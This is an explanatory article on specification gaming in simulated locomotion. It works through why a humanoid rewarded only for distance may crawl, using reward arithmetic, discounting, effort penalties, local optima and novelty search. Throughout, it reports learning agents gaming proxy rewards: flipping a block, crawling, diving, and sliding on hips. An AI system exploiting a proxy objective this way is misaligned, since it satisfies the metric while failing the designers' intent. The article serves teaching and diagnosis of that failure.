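# Specification gaming in simulated character control: why a simple distance reward makes agents crawl rather than run or jump

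## The crawling example and the ideas needed to understand it

Specification gaming is a failure in which a learning system scores well on the measure its designers wrote down without doing what they intended. Many of the standard examples come from simulated character control, a field between robotics and computer animation in which a program learns to move a jointed figure through a virtual world with roughly realistic physics.

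In the crawling example, a designer wants a simulated humanoid figure to run, or to cover ground by jumping. The designer uses distance as the score because it is easy to compute in a simulator and a figure that runs well covers a lot of it. After some hours of training, the figure moves steadily forward on its hands and knees, or flat on its belly. Its score has risen throughout and the software has worked as written, but the figure has not learned to run or jump. The failure is easy to see, but finding the mistake takes some knowledge of how such a figure learns.

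### How a simulated character learns to move

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Researchers often start from a ready-made body, such as the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, which is part of a free software library for this kind of research. The body has a torso, two legs and two arms, and moves in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. According to its documentation, the goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. An action is a list of 17 torques, or turning forces, that motors apply at the joints.

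The agent is the learning system that chooses those torques. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, count everything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so the figure's limbs and motors are part of the environment, as the floor is. The policy is the agent's rule for turning what it senses into its next action, and it is usually a neural network. Before training, the network's weights are more or less random, so the figure twitches and falls.

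An episode, or trial, begins with *Humanoid* standing, with a small random disturbance. At each step, the policy receives 348 numbers, including joint angles, velocities and the forces on each part of the body, and outputs 17 torques. The simulator then advances the physics by 0.015 seconds and computes a reward. The forward term of the reward is 1.25 times the forward velocity of the centre of mass, so a figure moving at one metre per second receives 1.25 per step. This cycle repeats for up to 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds of simulated time. *Humanoid* also has reward terms and a height rule that discourage falling and wasted effort. The designer in the crawling example leaves these out and keeps only the forward term.

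By default, the policy's inputs do not include how far the figure has travelled. Distance affects training only through the reward, which the simulator computes outside the agent.

The policy's outputs include some random variation, so the figure moves a little differently each time. After each episode, or a short stretch of one, a learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to better results than expected somewhat more probable. The algorithm is given no examples of running and has no built-in definition of it.

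Each adjustment is small, and a training run contains a great many. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall by running 2,048 copies of it at once and taking 24 steps from each copy per round of training. That makes 49,152 steps a round. Over some 13,500 rounds it comes to about 660 million steps, or five months of simulated movement, all on one laptop's graphics processor. (Bora's policy chooses target angles for the joints, and simulated drives turn them into torques. This is a common variation and changes nothing in the argument.)

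### The return

The algorithm does not try to raise the reward at any single step. It tries to raise the return, which adds up the rewards of an episode. For an episode of n steps, counted from the start, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ

Here G is the return, R₁ is the reward that follows the first action, R₂ is the reward that follows the second, and Rₙ is the reward on the step that ends the episode. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. If γ is exactly 1, the return is a plain sum of the rewards, which Sutton and Barto give in *Reinforcement Learning* as the simplest case for tasks that end. They also explain that an agent with γ at 0 is concerned only with its next reward, and that it becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1.

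The discount factor is usually set just below 1, but this can still greatly reduce the weight of rewards a few seconds away. Bora uses 0.99 with 50 decisions per second, so a reward one second away has about 61 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away has about 8 per cent.

The starting pose and the actions in each episode are partly random, so the algorithm is designed to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. Training uses no other measure of success, so the algorithm would not favor a run over a crawl if both produced the same rewards in the same order.

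### What the designer wants and what the reward counts

*Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many writers call it reward hacking.

The definition separates the intended objective from the proxy reward, which designers easily confuse. The intended objective is everything the designer wants, including requirements that seem too obvious to mention, such as that the figure stay on its feet and move more or less as a person would. The proxy reward is the formula in the program. Bora describes a proxy as a computable quantity that steers or judges learning in place of the real target. Designers need a proxy because a simulator can measure the displacement of a centre of mass in one line of code but has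 no ready measure of "running".

Krakovna and colleagues give an example of the gap between the intended task and the reward. Designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

The height of a block's bottom face is a fair sign of stacking if the block stays the right way up, and distance covered in a fixed time is a fair sign of running if the agent moves on two feet. In both cases, the designer is thinking only of behaviours for which the measure works, but the agent is not limited to those behaviours.

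A single joint can show the effect. At one stage Bora removed a penalty on twisting the waist because the penalty came from a robot with a different build. Bora still wanted a straight waist, but the reward no longer accounted for it, and the humanoid held its waist at the joint's 45-degree limit on every step. This policy earned an average reward of 27.4, compared with 25.7 for the corrected version, and fell less often.

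A designer who rewards distance is following respectable advice. Sutton and Barto mention that researchers have taught robots to walk with a reward proportional to forward motion. They recommend that a reward convey "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved", and they warn against rewarding intermediate steps, because an agent rewarded for capturing chess pieces might capture them and lose the game. The advice suits a robot that has to deliver a parcel, since its goal is to arrive and its gait is only a means. With an animated character, the goal is harder to separate from the method, because the way the character moves is a large part of what the designer wants. A reward for distance alone leaves out that part of the goal.

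Crawling is therefore a fault only when the designer wanted a different gait. *HumanoidBench* (2024), a set of test tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, includes one in which the robot has to crawl through a tunnel at about one metre per second. Even there, the designers did not rely on speed to produce crawling. Inside the tunnel, speed accounts for 40 per cent of the available reward, and body height and pelvis angle account for 25 per cent each.

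Krakovna and colleagues locate the fault in the task specification, not the learning algorithm. They note that a high score reached in an unexpected way is a good sign to someone testing algorithms, because it shows that the algorithm can find solutions, but a problem for someone who needs the blocks stacked. Better algorithms can make the problem worse, they add, because a strong one may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification, while a weak one would miss it and end up closer to what the designer meant. On this view, the designer of the crawling figure cannot expect a better learning algorithm to correct the mismatch between the reward and the intended behavior.

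The problem is also hard to notice, because the return rises as the figure learns to crawl, just as it would if the figure were learning to run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends recording measures of the real task separately from the training reward. For the crawling figure, recording the torso's height above the floor would be enough.

### Where the example comes from

People usually tell the crawling story without citing a source. No known published experiment matches it in every detail, with a humanoid body, a reward for distance alone, and a crawl where the designer expected a run. The online study notes *Reward Hacking* are typical. They list walking, crawling and rolling as ways a two-legged agent could earn a reward for moving forward, but cite no experiment.

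The best-known catalogue of specification gaming, compiled by Krakovna and colleagues, had around 60 cases by 2020, gathered from older lists and readers' contributions. A copy titled *Specification Gaming Examples* includes several similar cases, among them a simulated runner that hops and dives and a walker that slides along the ground, but no humanoid that crawls because it was rewarded only for distance.

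In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems, 16 of them previously unpublished, and observe that researchers seldom document such behaviour formally. The stories circulate as warnings or jokes. One of the 26 resembles the crawling example. In it, a simulated humanoid dropped to the floor and pushed itself along with its hips after researchers removed the rule that ended an episode at a fall. The match is imperfect because the researchers' algorithm searched for many different gaits, not just the fastest.

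The crawling figure is therefore best treated as a teaching example, and the evidence for its lesson comes from closely related experiments. Its mechanism is well documented, but accounts differ on the details, some of which matter. The story includes no scores, so nobody can tell whether crawling was the best the figure could have done under its reward.

### Specification failure and search failure

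Whether crawling earns a higher return than running determines which of two faults produced the crawl. If crawling earns more for this body on this floor, the reward favours the wrong behaviour, and more or better training will only produce a better crawl. This is a specification failure. If running would earn more but training settled on a crawl, this is a search failure. The crawl is then a local optimum, because no small change to the policy improves it, although a very different policy would score higher. A video of the crawl could be consistent with either fault. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), which trained a humanoid mainly on forward velocity, names both as sources of "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Its humanoids also moved very differently when training was repeated under identical settings, which suggests that the reward alone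 did not determine how they moved.

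## What a distance reward measures and what it leaves out

A distance reward gives the agent a number at every step for how far the figure has just moved. Write x₀ for the figure's starting position along the track, and x₁, x₂ and so on for its position after each step. The first reward is x₁ − x₀, the second is x₂ − x₁, and over an episode of n steps they add up to

(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − x₀

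Without discounting, the return is the final position minus the starting position. The rewards form a telescoping sum, in which every position in between is added once and subtracted once.

Rewarding velocity is equivalent to rewarding distance, because velocity at each step is displacement divided by the step's fixed duration. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* multiplies velocity by 1.25 and uses steps of 0.015 seconds, so every metre gained adds about 83 to the undiscounted return, however the figure gains it.

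Gökbakan, Caron and Souères (2026), in *LEAP*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to find a goal that it could see only from certain places. They rewarded it for each reduction in the cost of the remaining route and penalised it for each increase. If the robot walks off to look at something and comes back, the rewards and penalties cancel, so it loses only time. This suits a search task but is less helpful to a designer who cares about gait, because a figure that stands still for ten seconds and then sprints 15 metres in five earns the same undiscounted return as one that crawls at one metre per second for all 15 seconds.

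### How discounting changes the sum

When the discount factor γ is below 1, the positions no longer cancel completely. If the figure starts at zero, the discounted return works out as

G = (1 − γ)(x₁ + γx₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²xₙ₋₁) + γⁿ⁻¹xₙ

The weights in this formula add up to 1, so the return is now a weighted average of all the positions the figure reached, with more weight on the earlier ones. A figure that reaches the same point sooner therefore earns more, but how it gets there still makes no difference.

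Discounting can give early positions far more weight than later ones. With *Humanoid*'s step length and a discount factor of 0.99, the positions in the first 1.5 seconds carry about 63 per cent of the weight, while the position at the end of a full 15-second episode carries about 0.004 per cent. Later progress still influences training, because the algorithm repeats the calculation from every step. The algorithm in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, for example, scores each action by the discounted rewards that follow it. An action's score therefore depends largely on progress over the next few seconds.

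Suppose a simulated character crawls at 0.8 metres per second, runs at 3, and makes no progress while getting up. It is on its hands and knees with 15 seconds left. Without discounting, getting up to run yields more reward than crawling if getting up takes less than 11 seconds. With the discounting just described, that limit falls to about two seconds.

Discounting shrinks later penalties as well as later rewards. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a robot that earned its main reward only near the end of the episode, for being close to a target, but incurred penalties throughout, with larger ones while it walked. Because later penalties were discounted, the robot gained by delaying its walk, so the designers added a penalty for stalling. A reward for displacement at each step instead favours an early start.

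### What the formula omits

The formula depends only on position along the track. It has no term for posture, which parts of the body touch the ground, effort, smoothness, safety or resemblance to a person. If the tracked points on two figures move forward by the same distance at each step, the figures earn the same reward at every step and so the same return, discounted or not, even if one is walking and the other is dragging itself along on its elbows.

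In *REACH*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to walk and to crawl at the same range of commanded forward speeds, up to 0.8 metres per second. Rewarding speed alone could not have separated the two motions, so each reward needed additional terms. The walking reward has a target for head height and a 0.8-second cycle in which the feet take turns bearing weight. It also needed constraints on torso pitch, because the robot could otherwise have lowered its head by bending over instead of crouching. The crawling reward has a target for the height of the robot's base and penalties for moments when both hands, both knees or both limbs on one side are off the ground.

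A score based on forward velocity doesn't measure which parts of the body touch the ground, so it can miss faulty contact. Dharna and colleagues describe a humanoid that pushed itself along with its hips and kept its feet off the ground for nearly the whole episode.

A distance reward gives gaits of equal speed the same score, even though the effort they take varies a good deal. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares four fixed gaits of a four-legged robot by their cost of transport, which is power divided by the product of weight and speed. At 0.5 metres per second, bounding had a cost of transport 42 per cent higher than trotting. At 2 metres per second, the gait with the lowest cost of transport was pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together.

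The distance reward also leaves out smoothness and safety. A figure that lurches forward twice a second gets the same reward as one that glides at the same average speed, and a hard landing on the head lowers the reward only if it slows the figure down.

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* reports that its humanoids learned varied gaits, sometimes with no matching difference in learning speed or final performance. This is close to direct evidence that motions can differ, including in how human they look, and still earn about the same return. The paper's approach to rewards is deliberately simple, but the reward for its two-legged planar walker combines velocity with terms for how upright the torso is, how far the torso's height above the feet departs from a set value, and how much torque the motors use.

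### How the designer measures distance

To define a distance reward, a designer has to choose which point on the body to track, which direction counts and how to add up the distance. Each choice can change which behaviour scores best.

*Humanoid*'s reward tracks the centre of mass, while the reward in the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a flat two-legged runner, tracks the "tip", a point at the front of the body. The choice of point matters when a body changes shape or falls. If a rigid figure 1.8 metres tall topples forward about its toes, the top of its head moves 1.8 metres along the track, but its centre of mass moves only about one metre. The figure can gain this distance only once, so the effect matters most in short episodes or under heavy discounting. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem with height. They tracked the head for walking but the base for crawling, because a crawling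 robot's head moves as it places its arms.

The reward's forward direction can be fixed to the track or to the body. If it is fixed to the body, it turns whenever the body turns, and the summed reward no longer equals the net distance travelled. A figure running in a circle earns reward on every lap, even though it ends where it began. If the body tips forward, "forward" points toward the floor, so diving earns reward. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) report that their real four-legged robot dived for this reason until they projected its velocity onto the ground plane.

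How a distance reward is added up determines whether a character loses reward when it loses ground. *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules in one benchmark, in which a simulated humanoid has to climb a ladder and change a light bulb. For moving the bulbs and the ladder, the reward at each step is the change in progress, so a retreat cancels the reward from an advance and the total depends on where the episode ended. In a separate climbing task, the height term rewards only new record heights. The benchmark does not use this record rule for disposing of the old bulb, because a robot could then carry the bulb almost to the crate, drop it, and keep nearly the full reward. Similarly, a character rewarded for its greatest distance could lunge forward and slide back without losing any reward.

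Rewarding average speed is safe if every episode lasts equally long, since it then ranks behaviours the same way final distance does. If an episode can end early and the designer divides distance by the time elapsed, a half-second lunge at 3 metres per second scores higher than a 15-second run at 2 metres per second.

### Why distance alone does not favour crawling

These omissions explain why a distance reward permits crawling, but running would still score higher. In a 15-second episode, the hypothetical character can crawl 12 metres or run 45. If it ran for four seconds, fell over and lay still for the rest of the episode, it would cover the same distance as if it had crawled the whole time.

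If a body can run faster than it crawls, and the reward is only undiscounted distance, running scores higher than crawling. A fast roll or a string of hops might score higher still, so the best-scoring motion may not be the run that the designer had in mind. If the figure ends up crawling slowly under this reward, the search has failed to find the optimum.

An agent may crawl because its body cannot run faster than it crawls. Its motors may be too weak to hold it up at speed, or its build may be better suited to moving close to the ground. *MOBIUS* (2025) describes a real robot that crawls faster than it walks, and can also climb and roll. It rolls at 0.7 metres per second, which the paper gives as 600 per cent faster than its walk and 75 per cent faster than its crawl, so it walks at about 0.1 metres per second and crawls at about 0.4. With these controllers, a distance reward would rank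 crawling well above walking, and rolling above both, though other controllers might get more speed from the same body.

A ceiling on the rewarded speed can also remove the advantage of running. The humanoid reward in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* usually stops rising at 4 metres per second, which is too high to help a crawler. With a ceiling of 0.8 metres per second, the invented figure would earn the same reward for crawling as for running, and any small additional term would determine which scored higher. Heavy discounting can have a similar effect on a figure already on the ground, as the two-second limit on getting up showed.

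A heavy penalty for falling can make crawling the better choice, because a crawling agent is less likely to fall. *LEAP* deducts 2.5 for a fall, while the progress reward for a whole successful journey is at most 1. Suppose the invented figure faces a penalty in the same proportion, 2.5 times the 45 metres of a full run, or 112.5 metres. Suppose also that it never falls while crawling, and that any fall while running comes at the very end, after it has covered the full distance. Crawling then has the higher expected return if the chance of falling during a run exceeds about 29 per cent. With a smaller penalty, that threshold would be higher.

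### When an effort cost makes crawling the best gait

The remaining condition is a charge for effort, which many locomotion rewards include. Let the invented figure use 100 watts to crawl at 0.8 metres per second and 800 watts to run at 3, and let the reward be

reward = speed − c × power

where c is a weight that the designer chooses. Crawling earns 0.8 − 100c and running earns 3 − 800c. The two are equal when 700c = 2.2, so crawling wins once c exceeds about 0.0031 metres per joule. Put another way, crawling wins once the designer values a saved joule at more than about 3 millimetres of progress.

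| Effort weight c (metres per joule) | Crawling | Running | Lying still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 0.010 | −0.2 | −5.0 | 0 |

Crawling is the best policy only at weights between 0.0031 and 0.008. Above 0.008 (the last row), the penalty for crawling exceeds its reward, so the best policy is to lie still, assuming that this takes no power.

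That window exists only because this figure uses less energy per metre when it crawls than when it runs, 125 joules against about 267. If running took 300 watts instead of 800, it would use 100 joules per metre, and no value of c would make crawling best. Running would score highest until c became so large that lying still scored higher than both. An effort penalty can therefore make crawling the optimum only for a body that uses less energy per metre crawling than moving upright. *MOBIUS* again gives a real example, with about 65 joules per metre for crawling and 104 for walking on two legs.

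Real rewards have much the same form. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) give the standard reward for teaching simulated humanoids to walk as velocity − α × Σa², where Σa² is the sum of the squared actions and α is a weight. They trained one humanoid with α at 0, which they call risky, and another with α at 1, which they call cautious, and note that α is hard to set. Squared actions are only a rough stand-in for power. If the actions are torques, the formula penalizes a motor for straining against a joint that isn't moving, although the motor does no mechanical work. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) comes closer to the invented example. Its energy term multiplies the torque at each of 12 motors by the speed of the joint, which gives mechanical power.

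Experiments with four-legged robots confirm that the weight shifts behaviour in the expected direction. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a higher weight on power made the robot follow its commanded speed less accurately. Weights between 3 and 4 on the paper's scale cut power use by more than 30 per cent with a slight loss of accuracy, and training failed at weights above 10. *LoComposition* (2026) found a similar trade-off on rough ground, where higher weights made movement more efficient but the robots crossed less difficult terrain. Its robots still learned to move at every weight tested, so the collapse into stillness is not inevitable within a sensible range. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) reports that a single weight usually works only within a narrow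 range of speeds.

The default effort penalties in the standard test bodies are too small to change which of the invented figure's two speeds scores higher. *Humanoid* subtracts 0.1 times the sum of the squared actions. Each of its 17 actions can be at most 0.4 in size, so the penalty never exceeds 0.272 per step. Going from 0.8 to 3 metres per second adds 2.75 per step to the forward reward, about ten times the largest possible penalty. Even if the crawl took no effort and the run used every motor at its limit, the run would score higher on these two terms.

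## How training settles on crawling before it finds running

An agent rewarded only for distance may settle on a slow crawl even when its body could run faster. This is a search failure caused by the order in which the agent discovers ways of moving. The agent can learn to crawl through a series of small accidents that each earn some reward, whereas running earns little until several skills work together.

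### From random torques to a crawl

The figure starts each episode standing, and an untrained policy applies roughly random torques to its joints, so it soon falls. Falling forward moves its centre of mass about a metre along the track, while falling backward moves it about as far in the wrong direction. Falling forward is therefore likely to be one of the first behaviours that training reinforces.

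In the crawling example, the episode doesn't end when the figure falls, so the figure spends the remaining time on the floor with its joints still twitching. Most twitches only rock it in place. Occasionally an elbow or knee pushes backward against the floor, and the body slides forward a few centimetres and earns a small reward.

What the algorithm does with that small reward depends on how much the figure usually earns. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* uses a policy gradient method, which changes the probability of each action according to its advantage:

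advantage = G − b

Here G is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed the action, and b, the baseline, estimates what the policy usually gets from the same situation. A positive advantage makes the action more probable, and a negative one makes it less so. At first the figure gets almost no reward on the floor, so b is near zero and a twitch that moves it forward five centimetres has a positive advantage. Over many updates the useful twitches become more frequent and eventually join into a gait, a repeating cycle of reaching, pressing and dragging.

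The baseline rises as the gait improves. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the figure now crawls at 0.8 metres per second, so it usually gains 2.4 metres in three seconds. In one episode it spends three seconds pushing itself half upright and toppling over, and gains only 0.5 metres. The advantage of that attempt is −1.9, so the update makes it less likely. Before the figure could crawl, the same attempt would have had an advantage of about +0.5, and the update would have made it more likely.

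A body on the floor also gets more repetitive practice. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained several simulated bodies from nearly identical starting poses and then from a wide range of poses. The wide range cut a two-legged walker's final score by about three-quarters, but cut the score of a four-legged body called Ant by only 8 per cent. They attribute Ant's result to its stability, since it settles into much the same position after a fall, whatever its starting pose. A humanoid on its belly is similarly stable and can repeat the same few movements thousands of times, while an upright beginner goes through a different series of poses in every fall.

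Irpan (2018) gives a similar account of a *Half Cheetah* that learned to travel on its back. During random exploration, falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so the policy came to fall forward every time. Adding one burst of force turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once the cheetah flipped consistently, it always ended up on its back, and learning to push itself along from there was easier than learning to get up and run. Irpan calls this a "best guess", inferred from the finished behaviour rather than from measurements during training.

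In both accounts, the policy learns from data it generates, so a figure that crawls in every episode collects plenty of data on crawling and almost none on running.

### Why running and jumping are harder to find

A runner has to keep its balance, move its legs in the right rhythm and push off hard enough to leave the ground. Getting one of these right helps little without the others. For example, a stronger push-off only makes a badly balanced figure fall harder.

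Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe the same difficulty with walking. Their evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied the better-scoring members of a population of neural networks, each of which controlled a simulated pair of legs. Each attempt lasted up to 15 seconds and ended at a fall, and the score was the square of the distance travelled. Random controllers fall over, and so do nearly all slight variations of them. A controller that happens to swing its legs rhythmically has part of what walking needs, but if it falls, it scores no better than any other controller that fell. Over 50 runs, the evolved controllers travelled 2.88 metres on average, and more than 40 per cent of the runs ended with a gait of fewer than four steps. The task was unusually hard because the networks' only inputs were two sensors that registered whether each foot was touching the ground.

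Weak motors make the search harder still. Reda and colleagues describe earlier experiments that scaled a body's torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Bodies with lower limits got stuck more often, and below a certain strength they failed to walk at all. (At that point the cause may have been physical, if the motors could no longer hold the body up.)

Jumping is harder to learn than running because the crouch before a jump earns no reward. A figure that crouches for half a second gains no distance, while one crawling at 0.8 metres per second covers 0.4 metres in the same time. The jump can make up that distance, but only if a well-timed push-off follows the crouch. Until the agent combines the two, crouching only lowers the return, so training makes it less likely.

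Small, unconnected random variations rarely produce a push-off, which needs several joints to work together. Suppose a jump needs both hips and both knees to extend together for 0.15 seconds, which is ten of *Humanoid*'s steps, and each of those 40 torques independently has an even chance of pointing the right way. The chance that all 40 do is about one in a trillion, and Bora's whole training run lasted about 660 million steps. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because real jumps tolerate some errors and a policy that already straightens its legs now and then has far better odds.

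The same problem arises in computer games. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Seaquest, an Atari submarine game. Surfacing for air earns no immediate reward but lets the player keep scoring. Agents trained on reward alone stayed at the bottom shooting fish until their air ran out, and their median score levelled off at 960. Agents trained partly to behave in new ways learned to surface and reached 2,330.

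### Crawling as a local optimum

Each update changes the network's weights only slightly. The algorithm in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* also penalises updates that change the policy too much, because large changes make learning unstable. If the figure already crawls well, small changes to the weights produce a slightly different crawl, or a crawl interrupted by attempts to get up. If none of these has a higher expected return, the crawl is a local optimum. Running may score far higher, but it requires very different weights, and many of the policies in between make the figure stumble and fall.

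Even a small addition to the crawl may not increase the return. A figure that starts on its feet could take one stride before dropping to the ground. If it gains half a metre from the stride but loses more than about 0.6 seconds of crawling time to the harder landing, the return falls.

An invented example shows how skilled a runner has to be before running pays. An episode lasts 10 seconds but ends early if the figure falls and hits its head on the floor. The figure can crawl at 0.8 metres per second without any risk of this, so crawling earns 8 metres. It can also run at 3 metres per second, but with a constant risk of falling, at a rate of h falls per second. The chance that it is still running after t seconds is e^(−ht). Adding up the distance over the 10 seconds gives

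expected distance = 3(1 − e^(−10h)) / h

| Fall rate h (per second) | Average time before a fall, with no time limit | Expected distance by running | Distance by crawling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 3 m | 8 m |
| 0.5 | 2 seconds | 6 m | 8 m |
| 0.365 | 2.7 seconds | 8 m | 8 m |
| 0.1 | 10 seconds | 19 m | 8 m |
| 0 | never falls | 30 m | 8 m |

A novice runner that falls after two seconds on average covers less distance than a crawler, while a skilled runner that lasts 10 seconds covers more than twice as much as the crawler. Halving the fall rate from 1 to 0.5 per second almost doubles the distance covered by running, but crawling earns more reward at both rates. Training can therefore steer the agent away from running before it has practiced enough to make running worthwhile.

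The break-even point depends on the rules of the episode. If a fallen runner could immediately continue by crawling, running would score higher at any fall rate. Heavy discounting also favours running, because much of the distance lost to a fall would have been covered several seconds later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.015-second step, running would break even at about 1.85 falls per second, so a runner that stayed up for only half a second on average would score about as well as a crawler.

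### How to tell a search failure from a specification failure

A designer can compare scores to find out whether the reward or the learning algorithm caused a crawl. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) calls this the Optimization Verification test and applies it to a helicopter landing with its engine off. If the algorithm lands the helicopter worse than a human pilot does, the designer scores both landings with the reward function. If the pilot's landing scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the algorithm has failed to find a good landing. If the pilot's landing scores the same or lower, the reward is at fault. The pilot's landing only has to be better than the algorithm's, not the best possible.

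To apply the test to the crawling figure, the designer needs a running policy from another source. The designer can train a second agent to imitate a recorded run or write a controller by hand. The running policy must drive the same body, with the same motors, on the same floor. An animation of a recorded run would not be a fair comparison, because it need not obey the simulator's physics. The designer then runs both policies for many episodes and averages each policy's returns under the original reward, with the same discount factor and rules for ending an episode.

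If the runner scores higher than the crawler, that indicates a search failure. In the invented example, a runner with a fall rate of 0.1 would average 19 metres, compared with 8 for the crawler. A lower score for the runner points to a specification failure. In the previous section's example with an effort weight of 0.005, the runner earned −1.0 per second and the crawler earned 0.3.

A low score is good evidence that the reward is wrong only if the runner is about as good as the body allows. A runner that fell every two seconds would average 6 metres and seem to show that the reward was wrong, although a steadier runner would easily beat the crawl. A high score shows that crawling is not the best-scoring behaviour, but something else, such as a fast roll, might score higher than running. In that case both the reward and the search are at fault, and a better search would replace one unwanted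 gait with another.

Ng advises running the test on many errors before deciding what to work on. If 95 per cent of a system's errors come from its scoring function, perfecting the search would remove only about 5 per cent of them. Gaits can differ between training runs, so a designer should test the crawls from several runs.

### Whether a local optimum counts as gaming

Some researchers would say that a crawl caused by a search failure is not specification gaming. Irpan uses "reward hacking" to mean a clever solution that earns more reward than the intended one, and considers it the exception. In Irpan's experience, the usual problem is a poor local optimum, caused by a bad balance between trying new actions and repeating those that already work. Irpan trained an agent ten times with the same settings to balance a pendulum upright, and three of the runs failed. The task is simple, and its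 reward rises steadily as the pendulum approaches vertical, so the result shows that searches can fail even on easy problems. It doesn't measure how often each kind of problem occurs. Krakovna made a similar distinction in the 2018 post that introduced the catalogue of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Krakovna acknowledges there that the category is vague, but limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

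The definition that Krakovna and colleagues later published with DeepMind is broader, because it does not require the behaviour to be the best-scoring one. A slow crawl can qualify even if the agent never found a faster gait that would have scored higher. The crawl earns reward for the forward movement the designer asked for, but the character is still unusable.

The disagreement is about what the distance reward literally specifies. A crawl is enough if the reward means "move forward", but if it means "move forward as far as possible", a figure that crawls 8 metres when it could have run 19 has fallen short. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the return, so the second reading is closer to the mathematics, and "weak optimisation" is the more accurate name for a slow crawl under a pure distance reward. The label matters because it affects what the designer tries to fix.

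Even so, the reward can be at fault when a search fails. Lehman and Stanley kept their evolutionary algorithm and its settings, replaced the distance score with another measure, and got better walkers. They conclude that the problem was pursuing the objective, not the algorithm. A reward has to both rank finished behaviours and guide the search towards the good ones. A distance reward can rank running above crawling and still give a crawling agent no usable path to running.

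### Searching for new behaviour

The measure that Lehman and Stanley used instead was novelty. Their method, novelty search, scores each controller by how much its behaviour differs from what earlier controllers did. The designer first chooses how to describe a behaviour. For the simulated legs, the description was based on the position of the centre of mass, recorded once a second. The algorithm keeps an archive of past descriptions and compares each new one with the k most similar behaviours on record:

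novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

where d₁ to dₖ are the distances between the new description and those k neighbours. A fall after two steps scores well if no earlier controller fell in that way, so the search can keep a useful leg swing that a distance score would discard. Once the simple ways of falling are familiar, a controller has to do something more complicated to score well.

Novelty search did not reward the legs for distance, but they travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 under the distance score. Its best gait covered 13.7 metres, about twice the 6.8 metres of the best gait found with the distance score. About 80 per cent of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait. Four metres in 15 seconds is still slow, and results varied widely between runs, but the comparison supports the claim that the distance score hindered the search.

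Conti and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated humanoid with a much larger network. They trained it with evolution strategies, a method that makes many random variations of the network's weights, scores each over a whole episode, and shifts the weights towards those that did well. They rewarded forward distance but put a three-sided enclosure just ahead of the starting point. With reward alone, the humanoid walked into the enclosure and got stuck in all ten runs, but with novelty alone it got around the enclosure and made slow progress. The most successful version began with reward alone, relied more on novelty whenever progress stalled, and shifted back towards reward when progress resumed.

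The obstacle in that experiment was a wall, so the result shows that novelty can help an agent escape one kind of local optimum. It doesn't show that novelty can get a crawling agent to run. The search distinguished behaviours only by the humanoid's final position, so it would have treated a crawl and a run that ended at the same spot as the same behaviour. To make the search find new gaits, a designer would need to decide in advance which features of the motion matter, such as head height or foot contact, and use those to describe behaviour.

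Seeking novelty can also hurt performance. On open ground without the enclosure, novelty alone and an equal mix of novelty and reward both scored lower than reward alone. In a separate experiment by Lehman and Stanley, a simulated robot had to find its way through a maze full of dead ends. Novelty search solved the enclosed maze in 39 of 40 runs, while search guided by distance to the goal solved it in 3 of 40. After the researchers removed two outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because the robot could keep reaching new places outside the maze without learning anything about the route.

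Designers can also make a good gait easier to find by changing the training conditions. In experiments by Reda and colleagues, one two-legged walker tended to settle on standing still, which earned it a bonus for not falling. The researchers gave it a wider range of starting poses for the first 180,000 interactions with the simulator, and returned to the standard start once it had a basic gait. They also suggest training with strong motors at first and gradually weakening them, so the agent can find a good gait before it has to move with less force.

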